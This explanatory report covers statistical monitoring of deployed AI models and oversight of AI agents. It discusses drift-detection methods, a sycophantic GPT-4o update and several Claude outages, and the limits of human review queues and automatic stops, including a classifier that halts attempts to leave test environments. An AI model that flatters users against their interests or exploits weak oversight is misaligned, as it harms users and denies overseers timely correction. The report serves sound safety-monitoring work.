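In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits. Shifting a digit sideways reduced the network's accuracy the most, even though people can still easily read a shifted digit. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently worsened the model's performance. How different an image looked to people was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model would fail.

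This method tests the average error rate since release, so it is slow to detect drift after a long period of good service. Suppose the refund shop tolerates an error rate of 2%, and its assistant runs at 1% for thirty days before an update raises the rate to 5%. The average since release takes another ten days to pass 2%, so the method could not detect the rise before then even if the shop labelled every decision.

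### Betting against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead. Their method turns the gambler from the canary test into a monitor. The gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each label arrives, that the model makes more errors than the tolerated rate m. If z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, each label multiplies the gambler's capital by

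1 + λ(z − m),

where λ is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/δ.

With m at 2%, a gambler who expects a 5% error rate does best with λ at about 1.53. Each error then multiplies the capital by 2.5, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.97. If the true error rate is 2% or lower, the game is at best fair, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%, as in the canary test. If the error rate is 5%, the capital grows by about 1.6% per label and reaches $100 after roughly 280 labels.

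The guarantee holds even when errors are not independent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything seen so far, never exceeds m. A fault that produces a cluster of errors breaks this condition, so an alarm about the cluster is not a false alarm.

A long period of good performance would drain the gambler's capital, the same problem that Page's cumulative sum solved for Wald's test. Timans and colleagues reduce this loss by basing each bet on recent results and betting nothing while the recent error rate is below the limit. In their tests, simply comparing the average error rate so far with the limit gave too many false alarms. The betting monitors kept their guarantee but took longer to detect real problems.

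Companies also replace their models, and evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They calculate that if a company certifies 100 versions independently, each with a 5% risk of a wrong certificate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. They therefore divide a single 5% allowance among all the certificates and keep one bet running through every replacement. They also require fresh labelled cases for each new model. In one simulated downgrade, when the new model relied on the old model's calibration, 16.4% of its answer sets omitted the right answer, against a target of 10%. With fresh cases, the figure was 9.9%.

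### Labels that arrive late

A monitor cannot react to an error before its label arrives. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which simulates a mental-health classifier, a monitor with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the classifier got worse. With labels a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps. With labels a month late, it never came, mostly because a month was 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. Tests on the most important inputs found no shift, so watching those inputs would not have helped.

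Late labels can also cause false alarms if errors are labeled sooner than correct decisions. In the shop, customers who were wrongly refused may complain within days, while correctly refused customers may never write. The first labels would then be mostly errors, even if the assistant was working normally. The shop can avoid this by choosing its sample of decisions before anyone knows how they turned out, and by waiting until the whole sample is labeled.

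### WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on the relative size of the model's errors, which is a more sensitive measure than whether each decision was right. For each labelled case, they rank the model's error by size against its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so a gambler who profits by predicting the rank has found evidence of a change.

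WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, to avoid alarms about harmless shifts in the inputs. If more young patients start arriving at a hospital, WATCH mainly compares the model's errors on them with its earlier errors on young patients. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved beyond what the model can handle. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

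The researchers compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods on three datasets in which that relation changed. The table gives the average number of cases before the alarm:

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Earlier method, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Earlier method, same rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
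| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict limit on false alarms, but had little or no advantage on two of the datasets when occasional false alarms were acceptable. A version without the weighting was about as fast, so the weighting mainly helps by preventing needless alarms.

WATCH assumes that its estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed is correct. It also assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order, a condition that early versions of the paper left out. It needs a label for every case it ranks. Because it tests for any change in the errors, an improvement in the model could also trigger an alarm.

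### Labels from another model

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for human labels by having a second model label most cases and using a few human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the second model marks 3% of 1,500 refund decisions as wrong. Employees check another 100 and find four errors, but the second model marks only two of those 100 as wrong. It therefore understates the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 5%.

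The correction removes the bias on average, however bad the second model is, as long as employees check a random sample of decisions from the same stream. The correction fails if they check only complaints. A weak second model saves less time but doesn't cause extra false alarms. If the second model shared the assistant's fault, all the evidence would have to come from the human labels.

In tests, adding model-made labels to human ones modestly shortened the delay before a decline was detected. With one human label and 15 model-made labels at each step, the method detected a decline in an image classifier about 160 steps after the error rate passed the limit. A monitor that used only the human labels took about 200 steps, and one that used no human labels never raised an alarm. For a small language model answering questions, the delay was about 220 steps with both kinds of label and 250 with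 human labels alone. Better labelling models shortened the delay. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most companies would accept.

### Evidence and waiting

An organization with few reviewers must also decide when to use them. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) asks how quickly any monitor can detect errors if it may check only a share b of decisions during normal operation. Once errors appear, this cap no longer applies, and the organization may check every decision.

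Suppose the shop chooses its checks using only the labels it already has. Let r be the error rate after a fault begins and m the highest rate the shop tolerates. The shop also sets a number A so that the chance of a false alarm within the first n decisions is at most n/A. Cao proves that the worst-case delay, measured by Lorden's standard, is at least about

log A/h(r) + 1/b

decisions, where

h(r) = r log(r/m) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − m)].

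This is the Kullback–Leibler information from the factory formulas, with the tolerated rate in place of the usual one. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if the shop checks every decision. The second term is the wait for the next check. The two are added together because past labels contain no information about a fault that has not yet affected a checked decision.

With b at 1%, a shop might check every hundredth decision. If a fault begins just after a check, 99 decisions pass before the next one. A fault that begins at a random moment waits about 50 on average, but the worst case includes the whole gap. For a tolerated rate of 2% and A at 10 billion, the two parts are:

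| Error rate after the fault | Evidence | Waiting | Total decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 10,400 | 100 | 10,500 |
| 5% | 1,410 | 100 | 1,510 |
| 20% | 77 | 100 | 177 |
| 90% | 7 | 100 | 107 |

Waiting therefore matters most for severe faults, which show up after a few checks. The totals are approximate because the exact bound subtracts a smaller correction.

The result applies when b is small and A is at least 1/b⁵. At b = 1%, A must be at least 10 billion, or about 2,700 years of the shop's claims, which is far stricter than the shop needs. If A is only 1/b³, or a million, Cao proves about half the waiting term. The full term also holds for large A if the budget b shrinks as c/log A for some fixed c. The bound is then (1/h(r) + 1/c) log A, and neither part becomes negligible.

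A limit on the average time before a false alarm would not be enough. Suppose a company chooses at random on the first day between two plans. With 99% probability, it raises an alarm immediately. Otherwise, it checks every decision from then on and makes its alarm threshold a hundred times as strict. On average it checks 1% of decisions and meets the limit, yet whenever monitoring continues past the first day, there is no wait between checks. Nobody would want such a monitor, and Cao's condition on early false alarms excludes it.

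The evidence term also shows why it helps to check more once errors appear, as Dodge's inspectors did. A shop that kept checking only 1% of decisions would need about 141,000 decisions, or two weeks, to detect the rise to 5%, compared with under four hours if it checked more. But practical rules do much worse than the bound. In Cao's simulations, the best of twelve rules based on past labels took 33 to 39 times 1/b longer than checking everything. It is not known whether any such rule can reach the bound.

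### Letting the inputs trigger checks

Inputs can show when it is worth checking a model for errors, although they cannot prove that errors have increased. Cao's trigger compares each block of recent inputs with normal ones. If the block looks unusual, the monitor requests a label for every decision in the next block. The alarm still depends only on labels. When a harmful change also shifts the inputs clearly enough, the trigger removes the 1/b wait, to a first approximation.

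Cao tested the idea on American census records from 2018, using a model trained on Californians to predict income. The model was wrong for 17.1% of Californians, and the limit was 20.1%. The inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts, so an alarm based on inputs alone would have treated the two places alike. But the error rate rose to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC.

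When the simulated stream switched from California to South Dakota, the average number of decisions before an alarm was:

| Share checked in normal times | Random checks at a constant rate | Best of three rules based on past labels | Input trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82,900 | 3,970 | 1,160 |
| 0.5% | 155,600 | 7,010 | 1,230 |
| 0.2% | 196,000 | 16,300 | 1,290 |

Runs with no alarm count as 200,000 decisions, so the larger figures for random checks are too low. Checking every decision raised an alarm after about 880 decisions, so the trigger came close to the best possible result with a small fraction of the labels.

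The trigger can miss a rise in the error rate when the inputs stay the same. Cao simulated this by reversing some of the correct answers at random. With 1% of decisions checked, the trigger missed the change in 153 of 500 runs. A rule based on past labels found it every time, after about 4,900 decisions on average. A hybrid that splits the checks between the two methods also found it every time, but took about 9,600 decisions.

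Faulty updates often change the model but not its inputs, as the refund shop's date rule changes the assistant but not the claims. The shop could still monitor the assistant's answers, which are also free to observe. If the assistant normally refuses 1,000 claims a day, the fault would raise that to 1,600, enough to trigger extra checks.

Harmless shifts make the trigger request many unnecessary labels. After the switch to Washington, where the model was more accurate than before, the monitor requested labels for more than 99.7% of decisions. For the refund shop, that would mean about 500 hours of checking a day. A modified version accepts the new inputs as normal once enough labels show that the error rate is below the limit. This cut the checking to about 2% of decisions and caused no false alarms in 500 runs, but Cao tried it only on the income data.

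### What an alarm should trigger

When an alarm shows that the error rate is too high, the right response depends on the cause. If an update introduced the fault, engineers can go back to the previous version. If customers have started making a new kind of claim, the previous version will probably fail on it too, and the model needs new training data. If the cause is unclear or there are too few labels to retrain the model, a person has to investigate.

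*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) turns these choices into a fixed procedure. The system retrains only if it has detected a change, has labels for at least 70% of the training window and has measured a large enough loss of accuracy. If a change is apparent but one of the other conditions fails, it alerts a person. Each retrained model first handles a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays available. The system returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the incoming data look corrupted. After corruption, it normally waits for clean data before retraining, because a model trained on corrupted data would learn false patterns.

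Late labels slow this procedure at three points, because the system waits for them before retraining and again in each of the two release stages. With the researchers' default settings, a full cycle takes about 6,400 decisions, 2,400 of which pass while the system waits for labels. If the refund shop's labels took a week to arrive, these waits alone would add up to three weeks.

The procedure did not clearly beat simpler ones across 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies with frequent retraining did best, although the differences in rank were not significant. When the penalty was higher, the full procedure beat three simpler policies on four streams, within a limited range of penalties. When retraining carried the same penalty as one error, removing the staged release improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. But the scoring penalized every error equally,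 so it could not fully reflect the value of a staged release in preventing a rare, severe failure.

Retraining can also be pointless when the error rate really has risen. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, use the example of police districts. If calls increase evenly across a city, every district gets busier but the old boundaries are still the best ones, whereas new boundaries would help if calls moved to one neighbourhood. Their test therefore measures how much worse the current decision is than the best available alternative, assuming that analysts know the general form of the planners' goal. In the refund shop, more unreadable receipts could likewise raise the error rate without making retraining worthwhile.

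## Faulty model updates and fast agents, 2025–2026

A monitor that counts errors works only if someone recognises them, and a chatbot's users may be pleased with a bad answer. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of three episodes in which their tests failed to catch faulty updates. Both companies also run many AI agents internally, and these can do a lot of work in the hours before a person intervenes.

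### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

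The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and gave the update to a small number of users, much as in a canary release. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

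The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, however large the trial is. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing such impressions against favourable metrics.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, and full repair took nearly two more.

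OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the faulty update in advance, so users who noticed a difference had less reason to connect it with a release.

### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's next episode, by contrast, involved no change to its Claude models. The bugs were in the systems that run them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three:

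- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for much longer texts.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or mistakes into code.
- From 25 or 26 August, new code triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The model then sometimes lost the likeliest next word from its options. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

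The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers share work made it much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too, so errors were correlated within each conversation. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a single conversation, and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server. If each message is routed independently, about 550 people have one or two misrouted messages each. If every message in a conversation goes to the same server, eight people have all 100 of their messages misrouted and everyone else has none. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case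 eight people report a serious problem that nobody else can reproduce.

For its first 24 days, the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, which made it in effect an unmonitored canary release. Engineers could have compared the affected requests with the rest, but they did not know that the two groups existed.

User complaints alerted Anthropic to the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reported that complaints had been growing mainly since late August. They increased sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, shows that the company opened an investigation in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared.

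In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the company gives two reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task may miss it. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. Such rules protect customers but limit the share of conversations that can be reviewed, so a company that keeps them needs other evidence of faults.

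Engineers removed the character bug on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. They withdrew the code that triggered the compiler bug on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live service and better tools for investigating complaints. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn objects that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and planned only to rely more on broad evaluations. A unit test might still have missed the compiler bug, which came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Stray Chinese characters are much easier to test for, and Anthropic has added a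 check for them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users began complaining about Claude Code again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before acting, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting, and Anthropic made it more visible, but most kept the default. The company restored the higher default on 7 April. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and users disliked it, so whether it counts as a fault depends on whose standard is used.

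The second change, on 26 March, was plainly a fault. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting the old reasoning on every later turn. The agent continued working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

This fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that runs without an hour's break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the fault on 10 April.

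On 16 April, Anthropic told the agent to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had started to investigate in early March, but could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes better evidence from a user, Stella Laurenzo, whose audit of 6,852 session files found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. The audit could not show which release was responsible. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation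 but can stay hidden in an automated process until several tasks later.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run broad tests for each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also promised to wait before releasing changes that might reduce quality, and then to release them gradually. It gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When engineers replayed the faulty change with that context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. A better reviewer with more evidence would have helped in this case, but one bug is not enough to show how often it would.

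### How overlapping changes hide a fault

The table shows how long each change in the three episodes was active.

| Change | Affected users or requests | Began | Main repair | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic update | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | some requests to three models | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
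| Compiler bug | some Haiku 3.5 requests, probably others | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 or 5 September | about 10 |
| Less reasoning | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | Claude Code users | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The update that reached everyone was among the quickest to be withdrawn. A fault that reaches few people does less harm per day, but it barely changes the average for the whole service. Suppose 10% of answers normally disappoint users, and 20% do when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall figure rises only to 10.08%. Detecting that rise takes about 3.9 million checked answers, according to the formula for the fastest possible alarm with one false alarm allowed per million checks. If engineers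 sorted the answers by server, they would need only about 310 from the affected group, and a random sample of 39,000 would contain that many.

Several faults together can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose the refund shop receives half its claims through a website and half through an app, and normally makes 50 wrong refusals a day in each. A fault adds 600 a day on the website. Engineers fix it on Monday, but an update to the app that same day adds 600 on the app. The total stays at 700, so anyone who looks only at the total will think the repair did nothing.

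Something similar happened with Claude Code. At least one of the changes was active on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning default on 7 April, but the lost-reasoning fault continued until engineers fixed it on 10 April. The length limit took effect on 16 April. A user could reasonably have concluded that a single problem had lasted six weeks.

Gradual releases can add to this confusion because users then have different combinations of versions. With ten changes in progress, each on or off for a given user, there are 1,024 combinations. A company can still separate the effects if it assigns each change at random, independently of the others, and records which versions produced each answer. The other changes then balance out between users with and without a given change. The lost-reasoning fault depended on how long users left a session idle,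 so it did not reach them at random.

### From the flag to the stop

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any time, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. If all of them shared a fault, a 2.5-hour delay before review would allow 75,000 hours of faulty work, or about 37 years of work for one full-time employee.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI model reviews the full record of each of its own coding agents within 30 minutes of completion. This is quick for a short task, but if an agent makes a harmful error in the first hour of an eight-hour task, a review that begins only after completion may come more than seven hours later. The 30 minutes covers the automated review, and a person may still have to look at the result.

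Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report their "time-to-review-and-patch", the total time a monitor takes to flag an agent's action, a person takes to review the flag, and the company takes to remedy the problem after review. For a flagged fault, this is close to the oversight latency if it is measured from the first harmful action.

In the OpenAI incident mentioned at the start, the last of these steps took 2.5 hours, or 89% of the total. Perfect detection and immediate review would have saved only the other 18 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues cite a separate OpenAI report in which reviewers are expected to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Meeting that target would have reduced the total to 48 minutes, though it is unclear whether the target applied at the time.

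At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a model's use. A week is a long time for an agent that works around the clock, but these figures describe routine reviews, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's single incident, which was an urgent case.

The measure covers only problems that a monitor has flagged, so a company could report an excellent average while its monitors missed most of the serious faults. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to plant known flaws and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They found no published test of the human reviewers at either company. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

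### Review queues

Even a quick reviewer causes long delays if flags arrive almost as fast as the reviewer can handle them. Suppose a team can review 50 flags in a 40-hour week, so that each takes 48 minutes on average. If flags arrive independently at rate a per week and the team can review c per week, a standard queueing model gives an average time from flag to completed review of

1/(c − a) weeks.

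The model assumes that the team takes flags in order and that review times vary considerably. If flags instead arrive in bursts of B at a time, the average becomes

(B + 1)/[2(c − a)] weeks.

In working hours, the results are:

| New flags per week | Flags arrive separately | Flags arrive in bursts of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.6 hours | 21 hours |
| 40 | 4 hours | 52 hours |
| 45 | 8 hours | 104 hours |
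| 49 | 40 hours | 520 hours |

At 49 flags a week, the team has time for only one extra review a week, so it takes weeks to recover from a small backlog. At 50 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Correlated errors tend to arrive in bursts, because a monitor flags them together. The bursts make each delay thirteen times as long without adding any work.

At 50 reviews a week, clearing the burst of 5,000 flags mentioned at the start would take 100 weeks if no other flags arrived. If ordinary flags took up 40 of the 50 weekly reviews, it would take 500 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues expect that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but are unsure whether they could keep up with a severe one.

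The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that automated filters remove false alarms and pass about 50 agent records a week to researchers. Before this filtering, Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week on its most-used internal platform, according to a separate Anthropic publication. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review at most about 0.0001% of them. For OpenAI's coding agents, they infer from the company's March account that between 0.001% and 0.01% of records reach a person.

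Anthropic's filters pass 50 flags a week to its reviewers, who may be able to handle many more. A burst of 5,000 unfiltered flags would add only 5% to a normal week's total, and if the filters passed the usual one in 2,000, reviewers would see two or three of them. The 100-week queue in the example would arise only if all 5,000 got through. Otherwise, reviewers could mistake a serious incident for an ordinary week.

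Reviewers could clear a real burst much faster by grouping flags with the same cause. If all 5,000 flags came from one faulty instruction, reviewers might need to read only twenty before withdrawing it. But if one of the 5,000 had a different and more serious cause, a random sample of 50 would have only a 1% chance of including it.

Working faster can also lower the chance that a reviewer recognises an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that experienced programmers who oversee agents take shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passes its tests. It also cites a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in, such as during a rare burst of flags.

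Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a rise in a company's time-to-review-and-patch could warn governments that its reviewers are overwhelmed. But an average of completed cases would rise late. If 5,000 flags arrived on Monday, the 50 that reviewers completed by Friday would all have waited less than a week, and the average would still look normal. The number of unreviewed flags would show the problem on Monday.

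### Automatic stops

A company can avoid the wait for human review by letting software stop an agent as soon as it flags an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a system, which the company introduced for its tests of new models. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, checks for attempts to leave the test environment. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

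Pistillo and colleagues note that most blocking monitors stop only single actions, so the agent can go on trying others. Ending the task prevents this. But if the fault is in a model that thousands of agents share, the other agents still have it, and somebody has to decide whether to stop them too.

The main objection to automatic stops is the cost of false ones. Suppose the refund shop's automatic stop halts the assistant by mistake once a week, while a real fault occurs once every thirteen weeks. Each false stop costs $200 in staff time, or $2,600 for every real fault. The date fault costs customers $1,250 an hour, so stopping it 2.5 hours sooner would prevent $3,125 of harm, barely enough to justify the false stops. For a fault that refuses every claim, the automatic stop would prevent about $52,000 of harm. If false stops happened every day, they would cost $18,200 per real fault, and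 the shop would need to reserve automatic stops for the most severe alarms.

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by withdrawing the wrong code. A pause that saves the agent's work is safer than a shutdown, and because a false alarm then does less harm, the alarm can be more sensitive.

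A person must still decide whether a paused agent may continue, so automatic stops do not remove the queue. The agents do no further harm while they wait, but they do no work either. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If 5,000 agents were paused at once, managers would be under strong pressure to restart them all together, and a person could approve restarting agents with a fault that the stop had correctly caught.

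An automatic stop also works only if something detects the fault. If the monitor is an AI model, it may share the agent's mistakes, as judges in the leaderboard study did. The update episodes show that faults can also go undetected without an AI monitor. OpenAI could have set its software to withdraw the GPT-4o update if users rated it badly, but users in the trial had liked it. Anthropic's tests initially missed both the August bugs and the Claude Code problems, so an automatic rollback based on those tests would have left the faults in place until users complained.

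The case for automatic stops is therefore strongest where monitors already detect faults quickly but people respond slowly, as in the OpenAI agent incident. Withdrawing the sycophantic update immediately on Sunday would have saved less than two of the five days.

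## How often to review at each level of risk

Many faults set off no alarm, so an organisation also needs people to look for them on a schedule. It can set the schedule by working backwards from the most harm it will allow one fault to do, or by finding the interval that costs least on average. T is again the review interval in days, and h = λps is the harm an active fault does each day.

### A limit on the harm from one fault

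Suppose every scheduled review is sure to recognise an active fault. The worst time for a fault to begin is just after a review, because it then runs for the whole interval and for the response time τ. It does h(T + τ) of harm, so an organisation that wants to keep this within a limit B needs

T ≤ B/(λps) − τ.

The fault that makes the refund assistant wrong in 5% of claims costs customers $25,000 a day. The shop's limit is $10,000, so the fault can run for at most 9.6 hours. If the response takes two hours, reviews can be at most 7.6 hours apart, which means four a day. If the response takes twelve hours, the fault does $12,500 of harm during the response alone, so no review interval is short enough. The response time must include any time a flag spends in a queue, and if wrong refusals come to light only a week later, that week counts toward the 9.6 hours too.

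The $10,000 limit applies to average harm, so the shop should leave a margin. The limit corresponds to 200 wrong refusals, and chance alone can push the number higher. If the shop plans for an average of $8,500 instead, a fault of this size has about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

If reviews can miss a fault, the shop can't guarantee catching it in time, but it can make a miss unlikely by fitting in several reviews. If each has an 80% chance of recognising the fault, three will all miss it less than 1% of the time, so the shop could review every two and a half hours. If each has a 50% chance, the shop would need seven reviews, about 65 minutes apart. This works only if each review is just as likely to catch the fault after earlier reviews have missed it.

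### The interval that costs least

The harm limit ignores what reviews cost. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan published a method for designing control charts that weighs the cost of sampling and false alarms against the cost of bad output. A simplified version needs only three inputs. Each review costs a, so reviews cost a/T a day. New faults arise at a rate of θ a day, and each runs for T/2 on average before the next review, so undiscovered faults cost θhT/2 a day. The total is

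a/T + θhT/2,

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

T = √(2a/(θh)).

Suppose a review costs $1,000, a new fault appears once every 100 days, and each fault costs $25,000 a day. The best interval between reviews is √8, or about 2.8 days, which costs $707 a day in total. Daily reviews would cost $1,125 a day in total, and weekly reviews $1,018. A response time of two days adds $500 a day at every interval, so it does not change the best one.

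If a review recognises a fault with probability d, the average wait is T(1/d − 1/2), as before, and the best interval becomes

T = √(a/[θh(1/d − 1/2)]).

At d = 50%, this is 1.6 days. Duncan's own approximation has the same form but adds the expected cost of false alarms to a.

Most faults follow a change to the system, so they do not arise at a steady rate. If they are ten times as likely in the week after an update, the best review interval for that week falls from 2.8 days to about 21 hours.

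### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose a fault does a hundred times as much harm, or $2.5 million a day. The square-root rule shortens the interval only tenfold, from 2.8 days to 6.8 hours. The harm limit shortens the total allowed latency, including response time, a hundredfold, from 9.6 hours to less than six minutes.

The square-root rule allows more because it minimises the average cost without limiting what a single fault can cost. At $25,000 a day, a fault that begins just after a review can cost $71,000 before the next one. At $2.5 million a day, it can cost $707,000, even with the shorter interval. It can cost still more if such faults are rare. If one appears only once in 27 years, θh is the same as in the original example, so the best interval is again 2.8 days and the fault can cost $7.1 million. A large insurer might accept that, but a customer who cannot pay the rent would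 not.

An organisation should therefore calculate both intervals and use the shorter one. For the refund shop, that is 7.6 hours. Reviewing that often brings the total cost to about $3,200 a day, $2,500 more than at the cheapest interval. The managers can then consider whether the $10,000 limit is worth $2,500 a day, or whether the money would do more good spent on a faster response.

### Test intervals for safety equipment

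Engineers who protect factories and chemical plants have a more formal way of matching checks to risk. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as an automatic valve that shuts off fuel when the pressure rises too high. Such a valve can break without anyone noticing until someone tests it or the pressure rises.

The designers first estimate how often the plant will need the device and how often they would tolerate an accident. If dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years and they would accept an accident once in 5,000 years, the device may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard divides these failure probabilities into four bands, called safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

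The test interval T helps to determine which band a device can reach. Suppose a device breaks silently at a rate of θ per hour, and each test finds and repairs the failure. At time t after a test, the chance that the device is broken is about θt, and the average over the interval is θT/2. If there are two devices and either is enough, the plant loses its protection only when both are broken. For independent failures that chance is about (θt)², which averages (θT)²/3. But some failures have a shared cause, such as a wrong setting on both devices. If a share β of failures disables both at once, the average chance of having no protection is about

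(θT)²/3 + βθT/2.

With θ at one failure per million hours, a test once a year and β at 5%, the independent part is 0.000026 and the shared part is 0.00022, more than eight times as large. The second device makes a loss of protection 18 times less likely, compared with 171 times if there were no shared causes.

The same formulas give the longest test interval for each band:

| Safety integrity level | Highest average chance of failure when needed | One device | Two devices, no shared causes | Two devices, β = 5% |
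| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 weeks | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |
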